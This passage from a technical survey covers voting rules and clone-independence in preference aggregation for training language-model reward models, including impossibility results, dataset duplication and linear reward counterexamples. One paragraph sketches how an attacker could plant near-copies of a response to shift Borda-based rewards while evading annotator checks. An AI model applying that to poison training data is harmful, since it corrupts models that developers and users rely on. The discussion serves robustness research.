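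Applied to STV on the 12 ballots, the method picks the group containing a1 and a2 and then picks a2.

Groups of clones can overlap. Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer, and each annotator always prefers either the shorter answer or the longer one. The short and medium answers are then clones, and so are the medium and long answers. The tree stores all three in a line, and the method applies the rule only to the first two. If the shorter one wins, the method chooses the short answer, and if the longer one wins, it chooses the long answer, because the same majority decides every pair. If the two tie, it keeps all three answers.

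The transformed rule gives the same results as the original when there are no clones. If the original treats all voters alike, elects Condorcet winners, always produces a single winner or runs in polynomial time, so does the transformed rule. However, moving the winner up on someone's ballot can make it lose, even if this could never happen under the original rule, because the move can change which options are clones.

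That sensitivity is a serious weakness for text. In the earlier example, 62 of 100 voters prefer $a$ to $b$, and every ballot ranks $b_2$ just below $b$. The ordinary Borda count elects $b$. The transformed Borda count compares $a$ with the group containing $b$ and $b_2$, and elects $a$. If one of the 38 voters who prefer $b$ moves $a$ up to between $b$ and $b_2$, there are no longer any clones and the transformation does nothing. Then $b$ wins with 138 points to 125, so $a$ loses because a voter ranked it higher.

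Tideman objected to this kind of sensitivity to a single ballot. Ranked pairs avoids this particular problem because it never searches for clones. It elects $a$ on both sets of ballots, since one changed ballot hardly affects the margins.

Exact clones also become rarer as juries grow. If each annotator independently has a 1% chance of ranking another response between two paraphrases, the paraphrases have about a 37% chance of remaining clones for a jury of 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance for a jury of 1,000. Delemazure proves that ranked pairs, STV and Schulze also lose their guarantees when clones are only approximate, but these rules can fail less abruptly than a method that must first identify the group of clones.

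### Ties in a ranking

Reward training in the jury version of RLCHF requires a ranking, but Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that outputs rankings can be both anonymous (treating all voters alike) and composition consistent. Here, a rule that outputs rankings lists all of them when several tie.

The proof needs only two voters, one who ranks the options a, b, c and one who ranks them c, b, a. The options a and b are clones, and so are b and c. If the rule groups a with b, the group ties with c, and a ties with b inside the group. The tied rankings are abc, bac, cab and cba. If the rule groups b with c instead, the tied rankings are abc, acb, bca and cba. Composition consistency requires the rule to output both lists, but the lists differ.

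One of several ways around this is to have one fixed voter break ties in ranked pairs. This makes the rule composition consistent for rankings too, but gives that voter extra influence when majorities tie. Choosing the tie-breaking voter at random seems fairer, but the rule is then no longer composition consistent, even for single winners. On the two ballots, the random version elects a or c with equal probability, whereas a two-stage count with a and b grouped together would elect c half the time and a and b a quarter of the time each.

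Berker and colleagues also observe that the impossibility does not hold when the number of voters is odd. They outline a version of their transformation for this case but leave the details to future work. A developer who recruits juries can easily give each one an odd number of members.

The impossibility is therefore a mild obstacle for reward training. It arises from exact ties and the requirement that the rule list every tied ranking. A developer who needs one ranking per prompt could use abc in the example above, which keeps both pairs of clones together, but the choice between abc and cba would be arbitrary.

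### What pairwise data can support

A lack of suitable data is a bigger obstacle. Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, whereas STV needs to know what each person would choose after their favourite drops out. Two groups of nine annotators show the difficulty:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 4 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 4 |

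In both groups, a beats b, a beats c, and b beats c, each by 5 to 4, so the two groups produce the same pairwise data. But STV eliminates b and elects a in the first group, and eliminates a and elects b in the second.

Larger questions don't solve the problem unless they include every option. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, proved that no method can always find the STV winner among $m$ options if each person ranks only $m-1$ of them, even with unlimited people and questions covering every possible set of $m-1$ options. In the worst case, no method does better than picking an option at random.

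Apart from tie-breaking, ranked pairs and Schulze can be run using only the margins from pairwise comparisons. In the nine-person example, ranked pairs elects *a* for both groups. The developer still has to estimate the margin for every pair of responses, or 120 pairs for 16 responses. The transformation based on PQ-trees can't run on pairwise totals because it requires each voter's full ranking.

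Actual datasets often have even fewer responses and annotators per prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, has two reference responses for each training prompt and a median of two annotators. With only two responses, a prompt can't contain clones and any reasonable voting rule follows the majority, but if there are also only two annotators, every disagreement is a tie.

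A model that predicts how each person would rate every response can fill in the missing preferences. The developer can then run any voting rule on the complete rankings, but the result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model gives two paraphrases slightly different ratings and rates another response between them, the paraphrases are no longer exact clones.

### Systems built since

Berker and colleagues left RLHF methods that use composition-consistent rules for future work. No one appears to have published a reward model trained on the output of STV or ranked pairs. The closest experiments use other rules or have other aims.

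*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tests a combination of the Borda count and the Copeland rule, neither of which is independent of clones, as a step before the Bradley-Terry fit. With a nearly unlimited annotation budget, this step produced more stable rewards than comparing random pairs did.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of merging the rewards of different groups, an approach similar to the ratings version of RLCHF. On a ranking task, one method achieved an average alignment score of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a baseline trained on averaged preferences. The experiment concerned fairness between groups, which is separate from resistance to duplicates.

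The best working example of an IoC rule in a language-model system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to help groups find common ground in political discussions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the system. Group members write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze rule picks one. The system does this four times, then the members rank the four results themselves and Schulze picks again. The designers chose Schulze because it is independent of clones.

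*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this a simulated election, and it closely matches the simulated collective decision that Conitzer and colleagues proposed. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is evidence for the system as a whole but doesn't show how much the voting rule contributed.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that independence of clones (IoC) can be harmful in such a system. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and a statement insulting a minority 1% of the time. A list of 100 drafts might then contain 99 interchangeable summaries and one insult. If a slight majority prefers the insult, an IoC rule that follows the majority between two options must choose it, because the rule treats the 99 summaries as one option.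 The risk grows with the number of drafts. At these rates, about 15% of lists of 16 drafts contain at least one insult, compared with 63% of lists of 100.

Chooi and colleagues would let minorities block such statements. Under their standard, the proportional veto core, a group with a share $s$ of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer alternatives that make up more than $1-s$ of the model's output. In the example, any group larger than 1% that prefers the neutral summaries can block the insult. The majority can't block the summaries, because the insult is only 1% of the output.

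This approach uses the number of versions to judge which statements are fringe views, whereas IoC ignores that number. This is reasonable if the model's output is a fair baseline. But if the model writes a one-sided answer 99% of the time, the same standard lets a small group block the balanced answer. Chooi and colleagues accept that developers must carefully choose a distribution that voters find broadly acceptable.

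The case for IoC is stronger when participants supply the options. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents represent people in a discussion and can add a statement to the list if they think an important position is missing. The agents then rank all the statements, and the Schulze method selects the winner. The number of similar statements depends on how active the agents are, so it is a weak indicator of which views are fringe. A rule that counted copies would also reward agents for submitting more of them.

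## Whether duplicates distort the models trained in 2026

Duplicates can change what a finished model writes only if the candidate set contains several versions of an answer, annotators disagree, and the training method is sensitive to the number of versions. Each of these conditions occurs, but how often they occur together is much less clear because the public evidence is indirect.

### How much responses repeat

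Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies because language models often assign most of the probability for a given prompt to a few answers in a few styles, so repeated samples may differ only in phrasing, order or length. They add that the problem could grow as models get better at paraphrasing.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that on open-ended prompts single models repeat themselves and different models give similar answers. If so, drawing responses from several models would reduce duplication less than one might hope. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The 2025 paper's main example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found no such pattern when they clustered the responses again and labelled what each one compared time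 to. They also object to using the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because answers to the same question naturally have more in common than answers to different questions. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real.

Text similarity is also an imperfect measure of duplication. Two metaphors that compare time to a river may have similar embeddings even though readers strongly prefer one of them.

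Public preference datasets can contain fewer duplicates than the theory assumes. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pools several of them, and its main test set has 22,561 pairs on 12,554 prompts, an average of 1.8 pairs per prompt. A prompt with only one pair has too few responses to contain clones. The failures can still occur, because a reward model learns from all its data at once. The Paris experiment showed the effect without repeating any description.

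Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five open preference datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the choices may have been arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. Low agreement is weak evidence of duplication, since two very different answers can be equally good. The evidence is clearer in the code dataset, where some pairs contain two programs that do the same thing, but the chosen one has added comments. The rejected programs resemble the slightly worse copies that raise an answer's Borda count, but there is no sign of a rival answer that could lose as a result.

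The risk is also lower on subjects where annotators tend to agree. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Mathematics makes up 29% of one of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined and 17% of another. If all annotators rank the responses to a problem in the same order, adding copies cannot change the Borda ranking of the originals. The risk is greater for political, personal and stylistic questions.

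None of these figures measures how often responses are near-duplicates. A direct test would take prompts with many responses, add or remove paraphrases, retrain the reward model and check whether the ranking of the other responses changes. *Artificial Hivemind* includes open-ended prompts and dense human preference annotations, so its data might be a reasonable starting point.

### Which kinds of feedback are exposed

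Most developers of the strongest models do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, so research papers and open datasets give only a partial view of current practice. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) describes pairs as the predominant format and ranked lists as much less explored. LMArena also asks its users to choose between two responses. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that LMArena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to learn much about any one person's tastes.

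The format determines which failure to worry about:

| Feedback | Effect of duplicates |
|---|---|
| Pairs, or rankings split into pairs | They change what every response is compared with, as in the Borda count |
| A favourite from a longer list | They split the vote for the answer they repeat |
| Whole rankings, fitted directly | They can help the answer they repeat |
| Comparisons by one AI grader with a consistent ranking | They cannot reorder the other responses |
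| A grader or program that scores each response alone | They do not affect the scores |

If most comparisons are indeed between pairs, the reversal that Xu and colleagues found with longer lists probably affects little current training, and the Borda count's sensitivity to duplicates matters more. Checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid both problems because they involve no vote. Duplicates in the base model can still affect how often the trained model gives each answer.

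The result for whole rankings follows from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices: a favourite from the full list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. Haldar and colleagues use a version of DPO based on it as one of their baselines. Suppose that a list has $n$ versions of one answer and a single rival, and that everyone orders the versions at random. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the repeated answer, the fitted model ranks it above the rival when

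$$p\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+1}\right) > (1-p)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

An answer with one version needs a majority, but with two versions it needs only 44% support, and with four versions 38%. This is because an annotator who prefers the answer with $n$ versions makes $n$ choices in a row that count against the rival, while an annotator who prefers the rival chooses it once, and the remaining choices don't involve the rival.

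Haldar and colleagues were unlikely to see this effect. Five models answered each of their prompts, a single reward model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were well separated. Near-copies usually get similar scores, so this filter would remove many of the rankings that contain them. As in Tang and Feng's tests, there were also no opposing groups of voters, because only one reward model scored the answers.

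### Removing copies and planting them

As Halpern and colleagues say, developers can often find and merge exact copies before training. Published work on cleaning preference data mostly concerns other kinds of repetition. Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset from their five datasets, removing repeated examples because one of the five overlapped heavily with another. The new dataset was 30% smaller than the best original, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 on their benchmarks, up from 54.0. They also filtered by quality, task and reward, so the gain can't be attributed to removing repeats. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* removed 2,245 of 24,806 pairs, or 9%, because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the data. This keeps test questions separate from training questions but doesn't detect one answer worded ten ways.

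Under the Borda count, removing repeats also only replaces one arbitrary weighting of the responses with another.

Someone could also add near-copies on purpose. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives protection against manipulation as one reason to want robustness. In the earlier example, response B overtakes A once C makes up more than about 43% of the samples. If a dataset has 1,000 responses divided equally among A, B and C, an attacker could pass that threshold by adding about 180 near-copies of C. Strong optimisation would then magnify the small change in reward, as it did in the example.

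The attack would be hard to notice. The annotators would all answer honestly, so checks on their reliability would reveal nothing wrong. The planted texts would be versions of C, which would still come last, although they would help B. But the attacker would need to know roughly how people vote, get the texts into the comparisons and avoid any filter for similar responses. Outsiders have few chances to plant texts when a company samples every response from its own model. Open datasets and systems that accept submissions are easier targets.

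### When all scores share the same parameters

The proofs about the Borda count and Voronoi weights let training set each response's score freely, which a real reward model, with one set of parameters for every score, cannot do. The simplest such model is a linear reward,

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y),$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a list of features of the response, such as its embedding, and training chooses the weights $\theta$.

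Using a linear reward model can rule out some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other, so the middle response can never come first. If a clone-proof voting rule chose the middle response, this reward model couldn't represent that choice.

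The proof that a fitted linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference comes from Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Their counterexample has three responses and a near-copy of each. With convenient numbers, four of the six are:

| Response | Features | Value to two thirds of annotators | Value to the other third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
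| $b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$, the near-copy of $c$ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The near-copies of $a$ and $b$ have a first feature 0.01 lower than the originals. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

Take $a$, $b$ and $c$ first. Two thirds of annotators rank them in that order and one third in the reverse order, and the Bradley-Terry fit spaces them evenly, 0.47 apart. Since $a$ and $b$ differ only in the first feature, its weight must be 0.47. That already accounts for the whole gap between $b$ and $c$, so the second feature gets a weight of zero. Adding the near-copies changes the weights only slightly, to about 0.46 and 0.02, and $c'$ ends up about 0.004 below $c$. (The printed proof uses a wrong parameter value, which Nasipuri and colleagues say can be corrected.)

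This mistake barely changes the loss. Because $c$ and $c'$ have almost the same score, their comparison adds about $\ln 2$ per annotator to the loss whichever comes first, while comparisons between distant responses have far more influence on the weights.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) asked whether a more flexible reward model would solve the problem. They treated principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a reversal means a response worse on every principle gets the higher reward. They proved that reversals remain possible when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Both proofs again place a response beside its near-copy, then arrange the other responses so that the best-fitting reward model slopes the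 wrong way at that point.

A more flexible model requires a larger counterexample. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the responses are fixed first, a flexible enough model can give each one any score, and the guarantee holds again. They conjecture that their result extends to transformers of any fixed size. Even if it does, that would not show whether real data contain such arrangements of responses.

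### What shared parameters mean for clones

Robustness to approximate clones requires near-copies to get nearly equal rewards, and these counterexamples don't violate that condition. In the example above, the reward gap of 0.004 would change the ratio of the two probabilities by about 4% with $\beta = 0.1$. That hardly matters if $c$ and $c'$ are paraphrases, but it matters more if one has a wrong digit, because the reward model then fails to learn a distinction that every annotator makes.

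The other condition, that existing rewards barely change when a copy is added, is harder to meet. Suppose the data contain only $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone adds an exact copy of $c$. The fitted weights change from (0.47, 0) to (0.36, 0.17). The order of $a$, $b$ and $c$ stays the same, but the ranking of two responses to a different prompt can reverse. If the first response's features minus the second's are (−1, 3), the first scored 0.47 lower before the copy was added and scores 0.14 higher afterwards. This can't happen when every response has its own free score. One prompt among thousands would have little effect, so in practice the risk comes from duplication that follows a pattern, such as a stock refusal that appears under many prompts.

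Voronoi weighting should still protect against exact copies. The original and its copies share the weight the original had alone, so the loss for any reward function changes only by a constant, and the best fit is the same whether the reward is linear or a large network. The guarantee for near-copies is less certain to hold, because its proof relies on free scores. A network may also have many almost equally good fits, and a slight change in the loss could lead training to a different one.

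A method can respect unanimous preferences and still be sensitive to clones. Ge and colleagues first tried training on the majority's choice for each pair. This recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it, but they proved that every linear rule based only on which response wins each majority vote can reverse a unanimous preference. They then designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that some linear reward could put there without overturning a unanimous preference. This rule respects both unanimity and majority rankings. But when the features allow every ranking, it is the same as the Copeland rule, so duplicates can still change the winner when majorities form a cycle.

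Hollender and Kraiczy changed the data instead. They represent each comparison as an arrow between two responses in feature space. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, a fitted linear reward respects unanimity, provided at least two voters differ. If the lengths vary, this guarantee can fail even when the directions are balanced. Duplicates upset the balance by adding arrows in the same few directions. Rescaling every arrow to the same length creates another problem, because an annotator's arbitrary choice between two paraphrases then counts as much as a choice between opposing answers.

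Nasipuri and colleagues come closest to a field measurement. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine study, where the five members of each group ranked four statements, and fitted linear rewards on 768-dimensional embeddings to 500 of these small elections at a time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 17.5% of all the unanimous and majority preferences they tried to preserve. So reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside constructed examples, at least with linear rewards on fixed embeddings, but the figures don't show whether near-copies caused them.

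Their own method lets each response's score depart slightly from the linear formula. It searches for weights that need small corrections and break few of the required preferences, then keeps only the weights. This reduced the two rates to 0.4% and 1.4% on the same elections they used for fitting.

Duplicates can still influence this method when majorities form a cycle, because it must then drop some majority preferences. The suggested procedure orders responses by how many others beat them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one defeat. An exact copy of C also beats A, which gives A a second defeat and ranks A last, so the procedure drops the majority preference for A over B.
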